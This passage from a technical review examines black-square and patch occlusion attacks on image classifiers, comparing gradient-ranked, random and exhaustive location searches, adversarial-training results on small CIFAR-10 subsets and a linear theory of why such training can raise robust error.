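Unlike both scores, this multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, because a black square removes more brightness from a bright pixel than from a dark one. It also keeps the gradient's sign. If the gradient is negative, brightening the pixel would lower the loss, so blackening it raises the loss. The reverse is true if the gradient is positive.

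For pixel values between 0 and 1, the absolute-gradient score is an upper bound on the size of the predicted change:

$$\Big|\sum_{p\in W} g_p\,x_p\Big|\ \le\ \sum_{p\in W}|g_p|\,x_p\ \le\ \sum_{p\in W}|g_p|$$

The bound can be very loose. Suppose a greyscale image has three 2-by-2 windows of interest, and the four pixels within each window are identical:

| Window | Brightness of each pixel | Gradient at each pixel | Absolute score | Predicted change in loss |
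|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −0.3 | 1.2 | +0.024 |
| B | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.36 |
| C | 0.90 | +0.2 | 0.8 | −0.72 |

The absolute score ranks A first, although A is already nearly black and a square there would change almost nothing. It ranks C second, although covering C should help the classifier. A square should do real harm only at B, which ranks third, so the search tests B only if K is at least 3. Squared gradients give the same order.

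Ranking windows by $-\sum g_p x_p$ would put B first, with only one extra multiplication per pixel value. If the program takes the gradient with respect to the normalised image, it must also divide each product by the channel's standard deviation, because blackening a pixel changes its normalised value by $-x_p/\sigma$.

A score that ignores the gradient's sign makes more sense for the attack that Wu and colleagues studied, which fills the rectangle with optimised noise that can make each pixel brighter or darker. If every value in the window may move by a small amount $\epsilon$ in either direction, the largest first-order increase in the loss is exactly $\epsilon\sum|g_p|$. The absolute-gradient score therefore suits small, freely chosen changes better than it suits black squares.

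### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the signed product ranks the windows exactly. Suppose the classifier computes $f=\sum_p\theta_p x_p$ and predicts the class $y$, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of $f$. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, and its gradient at pixel $p$ is $-s\,y\,\theta_p$, where $s$ is a positive number that is the same for every pixel. The predicted change from blackening $W$ is

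$$-\sum_{p\in W}g_p x_p=s\,y\sum_{p\in W}\theta_p x_p$$

The square actually reduces $yf$ by $y\sum_{p\in W}\theta_p x_p$. The prediction is this amount multiplied by $s$, so both rank the windows in the same order. The window with the highest signed score is therefore the worst one, and K = 1 is enough.

The absolute score does badly here because it is proportional to $\sum_{p\in W}|\theta_p|$, which does not depend on the image. The search would therefore test the same K locations on every image. Clarysse and colleagues' formula for their hand-gesture classifier has the same fault because it sums only the weights, and the conference version uses the same formula. In their infrared images, the hand is bright and the background is dark. A window over the background could have large weights and get the highest score under the printed formula, even though blackening it would change almost nothing.

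### Why the ranking fails in deep networks

In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and turning a bright pixel black is a large change. Suppose four neighbouring pixels feed into only one unit, which adds them up and caps the total at 1. If each pixel has a brightness of 0.9, the total is 3.6 and the output is 1. A small change to any of the pixels leaves the output at 1, so all four gradients are zero. A black square over all four reduces the output to 0. If the network relies on this unit to recognise the object, the square could change the answer, yet every gradient-based score ranks it last.

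The first-order formula can also overestimate the effect of blackening a pixel. Suppose a unit outputs the amount by which a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.8, and zero below that. At a brightness of 0.9 the slope is 1, so the formula predicts that blackening the pixel will reduce the output by 0.9. The true reduction is 0.1, because the output reaches zero at a brightness of 0.8 and stays there as the pixel gets darker.

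The exact change is an average of gradients along the whole path from the original window to the black one:

$$L(x^{W})-L(x)=-\int_0^1\sum_{p\in W}g_p\big(x-t\,x_W\big)\,x_p\,dt$$

Here $x^W$ is the image with the window blackened, and $x_W$ is the image with everything outside the window set to zero. Top-K gradient search uses only the gradient at $t=0$. Computing gradients at other points on the path would improve the estimate, but each would take a forward and a backward pass for every window. A single forward pass on the blackened image gives the exact answer with less computation, so there is little point in refining the estimate.

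Experiments with scattered pixels suggest that gradients can be a poor guide to which locations to attack. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran several attacks on a VGG network and a ResNet-50, allowing each attack to recolour any 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph. JSMA-CE, which repeatedly changes the pixels with the largest gradients, produced a robust error of 42.6% on the VGG network and 39.6% on the ResNet-50. A version of projected gradient descent reached 87.0% and 81.2%, and a random search that used no gradients reached 98.2% and 95.8%.

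Croce and colleagues note that projected gradient descent gives accurate results for small changes to every pixel, but not when the attacker has to choose which pixels to change, because that choice is discrete. A black-square attacker also makes a discrete choice, but a much smaller one. The random search that Croce and colleagues used could take up to 10,000 passes and also choose colours, so their results do not show how well a search with K = 4 would work for a single black square.

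### What a partial search can get wrong

Like any attack, a search that tests only some squares can understate the robust error and the susceptibility but never overstate them, because the full search tests the same squares and more. If the partial search also tests the unaltered image, its estimate of the robust error cannot fall below the standard error. For the ResNet34 with a standard error of 44% and a robust error of 64%, the estimate would therefore lie between these two figures.

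A search that tests only some locations can wrongly favor either classifier in a comparison. Suppose classifier A has a true robust error of 60% and classifier B has 55%. If the search finds 50% for A and 53% for B, A looks more robust although it is less robust. This is most likely when one of the classifiers was trained against the same search, because training may have removed only the errors that the search can find.

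In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) placed patches of 8 by 8 pixels with optimised contents on images of German traffic signs, keeping them away from the centre of the image. They trained one network with patches only at a fixed position near the top left corner. Its robust error was 3.0% with test patches in that position, 85.6% with patches in random positions, and 93.9% when the attack could also move the patches to better positions.

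After each update of a patch's contents, Rao and colleagues tried shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and kept the shift that raised the loss most. This local search takes four extra forward passes per step. It helped most when the attack was otherwise weak. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed patches, three attempts of 50 steps per image found a robust error of 16.8% with random positions and 25.7% with moving ones. With 33 attempts, some up to 1,000 steps long, the figures rose to 60.9% and 63.3%. Much of that rise came from better patch contents, which a black-square attacker cannot change, but it shows that a small search can greatly underestimate robust error.

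### Testing random locations

The simplest partial search tests $K$ locations at random. If $h$ of the 961 locations fool the classifier, the chance of finding at least one of them is

$$1-\binom{961-h}{K}\Big/\binom{961}{K}\ \approx\ 1-\Big(1-\frac{h}{961}\Big)^{K}$$

For five harmful locations and 16 tries, this is about 8%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Harmful locations | 4 tries | 16 tries | 100 tries |
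|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 8.1% | 42% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 29% | 89% |
| 100 | 36% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Random testing works well on images where many squares succeed and badly on images with only a few harmful locations. An attacker would need about 430 tries, nearly half of the full grid, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five harmful locations. Training that removes most, but not all, of an image's harmful locations would make a network look much more robust under random testing than it is.

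Random testing lets the evaluator calculate an upper limit on the share of harmful locations it may have missed. If 100 random squares all fail to fool the classifier, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the image's locations are harmful. The evaluator can't calculate such a limit when K gradient-chosen squares all fail, because nobody knows how the gradient ranks the harmful squares.

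Random testing is also a fair baseline for the gradient search. A gradient search with K = 16 takes as much computation as 19 random tests, which would find at least one of five harmful locations about 9.5% of the time. The gradient is worth computing only if its 16 candidates include a harmful location more often than that.

### How much do these searches miss?

No published study appears to have run both top-K gradient search and full grid search for black squares on the same classifier and reported the robust error from each. Clarysse and colleagues could have made this comparison, but they used the gradient search to train their networks and the full grid search to test them.

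The closest measurement comes from Kimhi and colleagues, who used coloured patches and no gradient search. Their 50-by-50 "plate" patch fooled a ResNet-50 from at least one position on 84% of the images it had classified correctly. A single random position succeeded on 39%. They also used a segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, to place the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. This method succeeded on 46% without querying the classifier to choose the position.

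Covering the object therefore gained only 7 of the 45 points between a random position and the best one. The maps published by Kimhi and colleagues may explain this. Most of the harmful positions were on the object, but many positions on the object were not harmful, so knowing where the object is is not enough to find the harmful ones. The comparison is rough because the 84% may come from far fewer images, as the benchmark's first release covers less than 1% of the planned placements.

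Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that stand out or matter most, have also been little help in choosing where to place a patch. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) compared patches at the most salient, least salient and random locations. The most salient location gave a slight gain that was not statistically significant. Patches generally worked best when they were placed by the same rule used during their design, but this doesn't matter for a black square because its contents are fixed.

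Wu and colleagues compared exhaustive and gradient search as ways of placing rectangles during training. They trained one network with each method, then attacked both networks with stickers or patches. Their exhaustive search tried every position on a coarse grid. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack.

| Attack at test time | Training rectangle | Trained with exhaustive search | Trained with gradient search |
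|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | 7 × 7 | 90.5% | 84% |
| Patch over 15% of a face image | 100 × 50 | 97.18% | 87.42% |
| Patch over 20% of a face image | 100 × 50 | 81.24% | 57.48% |
| Patch over 20% of a face image | 70 × 70 | 63.23% | 92.19% |
| Patch over 10% of a traffic-sign image | 7 × 7 | 82.93% | 88.41% |

Exhaustive search produced the better defence in three rows and the worse one in two. The stop-sign result uses the best setting for each method. Wu and colleagues also report seven other pairs of results, with different rectangles and different numbers of steps for optimising the noise. Over all eight pairs, the average accuracy is 81.9% with exhaustive search and 81.1% with gradient search, and gradient search does better in three. The test included only 40 stop signs, so the advantage of exhaustive search could easily be chance.

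The reversal on traffic signs may have little to do with patches. The network trained with exhaustive search was also less accurate on unaltered signs (92.27% versus 94.69%), so part of its deficit existed before the attack.

None of these figures measures how many harmful locations the gradient search overlooks. A network trained on slightly weaker rectangles may be as robust as one trained on the strongest, even if the search that found them would be useless for evaluation. Arvinte and colleagues also compared defences for their face-verification task. Training with 4 or 10 gradient-chosen candidates gave nearly the same result under a square-patch attack (0.836 and 0.831, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Training on real photographs with random locations gave 0.700. Gradient-chosen locations thus seem better for training than random ones.

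### Measuring the gap and correcting for it

A full grid search already identifies which of the 961 squares fool the classifier, so measuring the gap takes only one extra backward pass per image. After ranking the locations by gradient, one can check how often the top K include at least one square that fools the classifier. One can use the same results to compare the absolute score, the signed score and random choice at every value of K.

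A cheap search can also make an accurate estimate less expensive. Suppose a search with K = 16 finds a robust error of 55% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The evaluator then runs the full grid on 500 images chosen at random from the 4,500 that survived, and finds that 60 of them, or 12%, are vulnerable after all. The corrected estimate is

$$55\%+45\%\times 0.12=60.4\%$$

The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. This takes 670,000 forward passes, 7% of what a full search on every image would take. Using the same number of passes for a full search of about 700 random images would give a margin of 3.6 points. The correction removes the faster search's bias, whatever its cause, because the 500 images are a random sample of the survivors.

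### Searches that use only the classifier's scores

An attacker who cannot see a network's gradients may still be able to submit images and read the score for each class. Each submission is called a query and requires one forward pass. Croce and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Fawzi and Frossard as one of the first attacks of this kind. It places an occlusion at randomly sampled locations in the image and does not optimise the occlusion's contents, so it closely resembles a black-square attack.

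Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, optimises the patch's pixel values as well as its location. It changes them at random, queries the classifier, and keeps a change only if it shrinks the true class's lead over the next class. The changes get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops when the classifier misclassifies the image or after 10,000 queries. Croce and colleagues argue that random search suits such problems because it only needs to produce allowed candidates, whereas gradient methods need a continuous search space.

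STROKE, a later attack by Gupta and colleagues, replaces the single patch with several thin rectangles at any angle. For its main ImageNet results, each rectangle is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The search tries 25 random rectangles, adds the one that most reduces the network's confidence in its original answer, and repeats until the rectangles cover enough of the image. It then refines them by removing one rectangle, trying 25 replacements, and accepting a replacement only if it lowers the confidence further.

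Refinement helps most when the area is small. With rectangles of 18 by 2 pixels on a ResNet-50, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% when the nominal area was 1% of the image, and from 95.6% to 99.4% when it was 2%.

The next table compares STROKE with Gupta and colleagues' own runs of Patch-RS on ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries. A failed attack counts as 10,000 queries in the averages.

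| Network | Nominal area | STROKE: success rate | STROKE: average queries | Patch-RS: success rate | Patch-RS: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 92.8% | 1,469 | 83.3% | 2,406 |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 98.4% | 796 | 92.4% | 1,557 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 1% | 95.8% | 1,106 | 82.1% | 3,589 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 2% | 95.2% | 1,131 | 94.3% | 2,915 |

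STROKE has a looser area limit than Patch-RS, which partly explains its lead. The program attacks many images at once and switches to refinement when their average coverage reaches the limit. Easy images need few rectangles, which keeps the average low while the program adds more to the hard ones. If the attack succeeds on half of the images with 0.5% covered, the other half can reach 3.5% before the average reaches 2%. Gupta and colleagues therefore call the areas nominal.

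On CIFAR-10, STROKE fooled a ResNet-50 on all 500 images, using 56 queries on average. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it also succeeded every time, with an average of 46 queries. Patch-RS succeeded on 97.8% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of 157 queries, and on 98.1% of CIFAR-100 images with an average of 99. The nominal area was 5% of the image, or about 51 pixels, which is about 13 times the area of a 2-by-2 square. STROKE can also choose the angles of its rectangles and use several at once, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well a single small black square would work.

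The CIFAR-10 experiments allowed 5,000 queries, more than enough to test all 961 positions of a 2-by-2 black square. Random search becomes useful when there are more positions than allowed queries. For example, a 32-by-32 square has 37,249 possible positions on an ImageNet photograph.

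## What exact evaluation shows about training against black squares

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's robust error against the attack used in training. Clarysse and colleagues found that it raises this error when the attack is a black square and there are few training images. They tested every network with a full grid search, so the result does not depend on a search working better on some networks than on others.

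### Small and large subsets of CIFAR-10

Clarysse and colleagues drew subsets of different sizes from the 50,000 training images, with equal numbers from each class, so a subset of 500 has 50 images per class. On each subset they trained ResNet18 networks for 100 epochs in two ways. Standard training changed the images only by random cropping and flipping. Adversarial training ran a top-K gradient search with K = 4 on each image, chose the 2-by-2 square with the highest loss, and updated the network on the masked image. For each setting, they trained three networks on the same subset from different random starting parameters.

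Adversarial training lowered susceptibility on both small and large subsets, but it also raised the standard error. On small subsets, the standard error rose by more than susceptibility fell, so the robust error was higher than with standard training. On large subsets, the standard error rose by less than susceptibility fell, so the robust error was lower.

The preprint also compares the two methods on four other networks, each trained on 500 images. The last column of the table is the robust error minus the standard error, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly without a square but misclassifies with one.

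| Network | Training | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error | Right at first, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Standard | 44% | 50% | 64% | 20% |
| ResNet34 | Adversarial | 52% | 40% | 66% | 14% |
| ResNet50 | Standard | 45% | 47% | 62% | 17% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 53% | 45% | 68% | 15% |
| VGG11 | Standard | 40% | 43% | 55% | 15% |
| VGG11 | Adversarial | 48% | 34% | 63% | 15% |
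| VGG16 | Standard | 41% | 48% | 60% | 19% |
| VGG16 | Adversarial | 50% | 42% | 65% | 15% |

Adversarial training raised every network's standard error by 8 or 9 percentage points. It narrowed the gap between robust and standard error by at most 6 points, so robust error rose by 2 to 8 points.

The fall in susceptibility overstates the benefit of adversarial training. For VGG11, susceptibility fell by 9 percentage points, but the share of images in the last column stayed at 15%, so the whole fall came from images that the network got wrong anyway. Correct answers did not become much more stable either. For ResNet34, the squares changed 36% of the correct answers after standard training and 29% after adversarial training. For the other three networks, the figures went from 31% to 32%, from 25% to 29%, and from 32% to 30%.

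### Stronger searches during training

A search with K = 4 tests only four of the 961 locations, and networks trained on weak attacks often fail against stronger ones, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. If that were the cause here, a more thorough search during training should help.

Clarysse and colleagues tested this by varying K on the 500-image subset. As K grew, susceptibility fell further, but the standard error rose by more, so the robust error went up. They had predicted this from their theory, because a better search places the square over more of what identifies the object. They did not train with all 961 locations, although this would have been computationally feasible for 500 images.

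The hand-gesture experiment did use a full grid search in both training and testing. The training set had 300 images, 30 from each of ten people, and the test images came from ten other people. The logistic regression had 40,000 weights, fitted to the 300 training images.

Robust error rose as the training square grew. Clarysse and colleagues could display the classifier's weights as a picture because each weight belongs to one pixel. After training with squares of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 pixels, the classifier relied more on the background and less on the hand. Background patterns can separate 300 training images by chance, but they help little in classifying images of new people.

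This evidence is weaker than the design suggests. The test set is small, and if the code followed the printed formula, which leaves out the pixel values, the search was not exact.

### What a weaker test could have hidden

Testing the CIFAR-10 networks with the gradient search used in adversarial training could have favoured the adversarially trained ones. For example, the search might find 17 of the 20 points in the last column of the table for the ordinarily trained ResNet34, but only 8 of the 14 for the adversarially trained one. The estimated robust errors would then be 61% and 60%, and adversarial training would appear slightly better, although the true figures are 64% and 66%.

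The comparison between values of K is even more vulnerable to this problem, because each network would have trained against a different search. A full grid search rules it out, but chance or differences in tuning could still affect the comparison.

### A linear model of the harm

Clarysse and colleagues explain the result with their artificial dataset, in which each input has $d$ numbers. The first, the signal, is $s$ for one class and $-s$ for the other, and the remaining $d-1$ are independent noise with a variance of 1. The attacker can change only the signal, by up to $\epsilon_{\text{te}}$ at test time and $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$ during adversarial training. The number of training inputs, $n$, is less than $d-1$.

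With so few inputs, the noise alone can separate the two classes in the training set. Some weighted sum of the noise numbers happens to be positive for every input of one class and negative for every input of the other. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that such a sum can achieve when its weights have a total length of 1. It is close to

$$\gamma\approx\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}$$

For $d$ = 1,000 and $n$ = 50, this is about 4.5.

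Logistic regression, if it runs long enough, approaches the classifier that keeps the nearest training input as far as possible from the dividing line. Suppose the classifier gives the signal a weight $a$ and the noise pattern a weight $b$, with $a^2+b^2=1$. The nearest input is then at a distance of $as+b\gamma$, which is largest when $a:b=s:\gamma$. Adversarial training moves the signal of every training input towards zero by $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, so the ratio becomes

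$$a:b=(s-\epsilon_{\text{tr}}):\gamma$$

If $s$ is 6 and the training limit is 4, the ratio falls from 6 : 4.5 to 2 : 4.5, so most of the weight is now on a pattern that exists only in the training set.

On a new input, the noise pattern contributes a random number with an average of zero. The robust error is therefore

$$\mathrm{Err}=\Phi\left(-\frac{(s-\epsilon_{\text{tr}})(s-\epsilon_{\text{te}})}{\gamma}\right)$$

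where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This is the main formula in the theorem, rewritten for a noise variance of 1. As long as both limits are below $s$, so that the attack is consistent, robust error rises with every increase in the training limit. The theorem also bounds the random variation in $\gamma$. In the example with $s$ = 6 and a test limit of 4, robust error is at most about 2% after standard training and at least about 10% after adversarial training with a limit of 4, with 95% probability.

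The table applies the formula to two datasets with $d$ = 1,000 and $n$ = 50, setting $\gamma$ to its typical value.

| Signal and test limit | Training limit | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 6, limit 4 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Signal 6, limit 4 | 2 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Signal 6, limit 4 | 4 | 0.4% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Signal 3, limit 2.5 | 0 | 2.2% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
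| Signal 3, limit 2.5 | 1 | 9.0% | 40.5% | 41.1% |
| Signal 3, limit 2.5 | 2 | 25.1% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
| Signal 3, limit 2.5 | 2.5 | 36.9% | 20.8% | 47.8% |

With the weaker signal and a large training limit, as in the CIFAR-10 networks, susceptibility falls but standard error rises so much that robust error rises too. With the stronger signal, training against the attack instead makes the classifier more susceptible, because it relies less on the one number it should use. Clarysse and colleagues describe both regimes in an appendix and argue that the one with falling susceptibility dominates when samples are few.

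More training data reduces the harm. With 500 inputs instead of 50, $\gamma$ falls to 1.4, and robust error in the third row falls from 18.5% to 0.2%.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that adversarial training can raise the standard error. It constructs a problem in which this happens when data are limited, even though the best predictor does well both with and without an attack. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and the harm must come from the shortage of data. The theorem by Clarysse and colleagues shows that in their model even the robust error gets worse.

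### What the linear model leaves out

In this model, adversarial training can match standard training but never beat it. With enough inputs, no combination of noise numbers separates the training set, so both methods put all the weight on the signal. The model therefore explains why adversarial training hurts on small CIFAR-10 subsets but not why it helps on large ones.

The benefit probably requires an object with several informative parts. Suppose three parts of a truck each add 1 to the score for "truck", the score must stay above zero for the classification to be correct, and a square can hide one part. If the square covers the first part, a network that uses only that part falls from 1 to 0 and is wrong, while a network that uses all three falls from 3 to 2 and is still right. Adversarial training favours the second network, but only if there are enough images to learn the other two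 parts. The linear model has only one signal, so a classifier that relies less on it can use only noise instead.

Theories with more than one kind of feature support this explanation. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) derived exact error rates for linear classifiers whose input features fall into groups that differ in how useful they are and how easily an attacker can change them. With a single group and plenty of data, every kind of adversarial training performed equally well. With several groups, training could protect some features without losing accuracy, but protecting others reduced accuracy.

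*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) divides each input into patches, some with robust features and some with fragile ones. Standard training achieves very low error on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can defeat the classifier by cancelling the fragile features and adding a trace of another class. Adversarial training improves robustness in this setting. Neither theory covers black squares, but both include other useful features that the classifier can fall back on, unlike the one-signal model.

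The model differs from real image classification in other ways too. Its attacker moves the signal by a fixed amount, whereas a black square removes more from bright pixels than from dark ones. Its noise numbers are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Its classifier weights a fixed list of features, while a deep network learns its own. Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training can also harm other classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, but they prove this only for the linear one.

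### How strong the CIFAR-10 evidence is

All of these networks, trained on 500 images, are too inaccurate to use. Their standard error rates are 40% to 53%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary networks trained on the full training set. The effects of adversarial training on them may not generalize to good networks.

Clarysse and colleagues addressed this problem with a second dataset, Waterbirds, in which they pasted photographs of birds onto random backgrounds. They trained networks, already pretrained on ImageNet, to tell waterbirds from landbirds while an attacker could blur the bird or change its brightness. Standard training gave a standard error below 10% even on the smallest training set they compared, but adversarial training still raised the robust error when there were few images. With blur, it raised the robust error at 20 images and lowered it at 50. With brightness changes, it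 raised the robust error below about 200 images. The effect is therefore not confined to poor classifiers, though these attacks are not black squares.

The gaps in the CIFAR-10 table are also small. For two networks tested on 10,000 images each, sampling error alone can shift the difference by about 1.3 points, and the ResNet34 gap is 2 points. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. All four gaps are in the same direction, which would happen one time in 16 if adversarial training made no difference. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all the networks were trained on the same 500 images, and another 500 might have given different gaps.

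Tuning is a more serious concern. Clarysse and colleagues chose the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to minimise robust error on held-out images. The chosen weight decay was 0.01 to 0.03 for standard training and 0.0001 for adversarial training. Standard training's penalty was therefore 100 to 300 times as strong, which could matter a great deal with so few images, because a stronger penalty makes a network less likely to memorise them.

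The comparison is fair if the researchers searched equally thoroughly for each method's best settings, but they may not have. The settings for standard training differ from network to network, while all five adversarially trained designs, including the ResNet18, use the same ones. This suggests that the researchers may have tuned adversarial training once and reused the result, in which case tuning could explain part of the gap. Results for both methods at every weight decay would show whether it does.

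Clarysse and colleagues also tested early stopping as a remedy on Waterbirds, keeping the version of the network that had the lowest robust error on held-out images during training. With 20 images and the brightness attack, early stopping narrowed the gap, but robust error was still higher for adversarial training (33.5%) than for standard training (29.1%).

The paper gave the black squares less prominence in its later versions. The preprint and a 2022 workshop version both opened with a figure about them. The ICLR version opens with a Waterbirds figure instead, moves the squares to an appendix, and omits the table of four networks. The new figure's caption stresses that the standard error is small, a claim the CIFAR-10 experiment could not support.

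In a control added to the ICLR version, Clarysse and colleagues tried attacks on Waterbirds that change every pixel slightly and do not single out the bird. Adversarial training then lowered the robust error even with few images, as it should if the harm comes from removing information about the class. In one version of this test, standard networks misclassified every attacked image, so adversarial training could not have done worse. The other version supports their explanation better, because adversarial training still helped against a weaker attack that did not always fool standard networks.

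### Why occlusion training helped elsewhere

Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial rectangles and made them much more resistant to stickers and eyeglasses. The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in how much training data the networks had and how much room they had to improve.

Wu and colleagues trained on 3,178 photographs of ten people and 3,509 of 16 kinds of traffic sign, or about 320 and 220 images per class, compared with 50 in the smallest CIFAR-10 experiments. Their face network also started with features learned from a large collection of faces. Before any attack, the two classifiers misclassified only 1.1% and 1.3% of images.

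Prior training does not prevent the harm by itself, since the Waterbirds networks had it too. It may reduce the number of images needed for adversarial training to help. On Waterbirds that number was at most a few hundred, far fewer than the number of images Wu and colleagues had. Occlusion training can also help without prior training, as it did for their small traffic-sign network.

The sticker attack also left much more room for improvement. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, black squares lowered the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by 15 to 20 points, so even a perfect defence could have recovered no more than that. Under the stronger versions of the sticker attack, even the best network trained against small changes to every pixel misclassified more than half of the stop signs, while training on rectangles brought the error below 10%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, too, occlusion training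 raised the error on unaltered images, from 1.3% to about 5% for traffic signs, but this rise of about 4 points was much smaller than the gain of more than 40 points against stickers.

A third difference is the content of the rectangle. Optimised noise hides part of the object and adds misleading evidence for another class. A network can learn to ignore the misleading evidence without giving up any useful feature. A black square adds much less such evidence, so resisting it depends more on classifying the image from the pixels that are still visible.

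Wu and colleagues' evaluation was not exact, because their attacks optimise the contents of a sticker or patch. Their searches may have missed some errors on the defended networks, but missed errors are unlikely to account for a gain of this size.

A large-scale experiment with a finite list of masks suggests the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted networks that still classify a photograph correctly when two large masks cover parts of it. Each mask measures 100 by 100 pixels, a fifth of the image. The nine fixed mask positions give only 45 different combinations, so an evaluator can test them all.

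During training, Saha and colleagues first found the single mask with the highest loss, then kept it in place and looked for the worst second mask. This takes 17 forward passes instead of 45. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, a vision transformer trained this way got 57.7% of test images right under every combination of masks, compared with 52.5% when it was trained on two randomly placed masks. More harmful masks in training therefore made the network more robust, the opposite of what Clarysse and colleagues found when they raised K with 500 images.

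Theory for linear classifiers also suggests that more training data improves robustness. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) found that the robust error of adversarially trained classifiers falls steadily as the number of training examples per dimension grows. It falls faster when the attacker may not change the true class, as with black squares.

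No one appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the black-square experiment. A good replication would draw several random subsets of each size, tune both methods equally, include networks trained on randomly placed squares, and test every network on the full grid. Saha and colleagues compared the worst masks with random ones, and Clarysse and colleagues compared the worst masks with no masks, so it remains unknown whether training on random squares would also raise the robust error on 500 images or lower it.

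## From black squares to arbitrary patches and positions between pixels

A full grid search works only when there are few enough possible attacks to test them all. A 2-by-2 patch with arbitrary colours has 2⁹⁶ versions at each location, and a square that can lie between pixels has infinitely many positions. If an attacker can use either option, a grid search over black squares gives only a lower bound on the robust error.

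Researchers have still obtained guarantees. Solvers can check a whole range of positions and colours at once, though so far only for small networks. Masking defences instead change the classifier so that it bases its prediction on copies of the image with parts blacked out. A short list of masks can then cover every possible patch, whatever it contains.

### Black squares between pixels

Suppose the upper-left corner of a black square lies at row $i+u$ and column $j+v$, where $u$ and $v$ are between 0 and 1. If each pixel darkens in proportion to the area under the square, the attacked image is a weighted average of four images from the ordinary grid:

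$$x^{(i+u,\,j+v)}=(1-u)(1-v)\,x^{(i,j)}+u(1-v)\,x^{(i+1,j)}+(1-u)v\,x^{(i,j+1)}+uv\,x^{(i+1,j+1)}$$

A linear classifier's score for the attacked image is the same weighted average of its scores for the four neighbouring whole-pixel squares, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. A square between pixels can therefore fool the classifier only if one of those four squares does too. The grid search remains exact for linear classifiers such as the logistic regression that Clarysse and colleagues trained on hand gestures.

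Deep networks have no such guarantee. Suppose a unit responds only to medium brightness, and outputs $1-2|p-0.5|$ for a pixel of brightness $p$. The output is 0 for a white or black pixel, but 1 for a white pixel half covered by the square. If this unit can change the answer, the position that half covers the pixel fools the network although neither whole-pixel position does. An evaluator could test positions a quarter of a pixel apart, which takes 121 × 121 = 14,641 runs for a 2-by-2 square on a CIFAR-10 image. This might find more errors, but it would still give only a lower bound on their number.

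### Turning the occluder into network layers

*OccRob* covers all the positions in between by describing the occluder as a small neural network. Let $a$ and $b$ be the row and column of the upper-left corner of a square of side $m$, where both can be fractions. The extra layers compute how far the square covers each row $i$ and each column $j$, and combine the two:

$$r_i=\max\big(0,\;1-\max(0,\,a-i)-\max(0,\,i+1-a-m)\big)$$

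$$s_{ij}=\max(0,\;r_i+c_j-1),\qquad x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+s_{ij}\,(\zeta-x_{ij})$$

The column value $c_j$ has the same formula as $r_i$, with $b$ in place of $a$. The number $s_{ij}$ is 1 for a fully covered pixel and 0 for an untouched one, and $\zeta$ is the occluder's colour (0 for black). The paper's example is a 2-by-2 image with brightnesses 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A one-pixel black occluder at row 1, column 2 turns the 0.6 into 0. Moved to row 1.5, it half covers both pixels in the second column, which become 0.3 and 0.36.

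This rule agrees with the area rule when the square is off the grid in only one direction, but the two can differ when it is off in both. A one-pixel occluder shifted by half a pixel down and half a pixel to the right covers a quarter of each of four pixels, but the formula gives $0.5+0.5-1=0$ for all four, so the occluder vanishes. For a 2-by-2 square with the same shift, the formula leaves the four corner pixels unchanged although the square covers a quarter of each. A proof from this model therefore applies to a slightly different occluder from the one a camera would record. The practical advantage of the sum is that ordinary network layers can add two of their inputs but cannot multiply them.

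The last of the extra layers outputs the occluded image, which feeds straight into the classifier. The combined network takes the occluder's position as its input, and the photograph becomes part of its weights. Marabou, an existing SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for neural networks, can then check whether any position in a given range leads to a wrong class. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. Unless it runs out of time, Marabou returns either a position that causes a misclassification or a proof that none exists.

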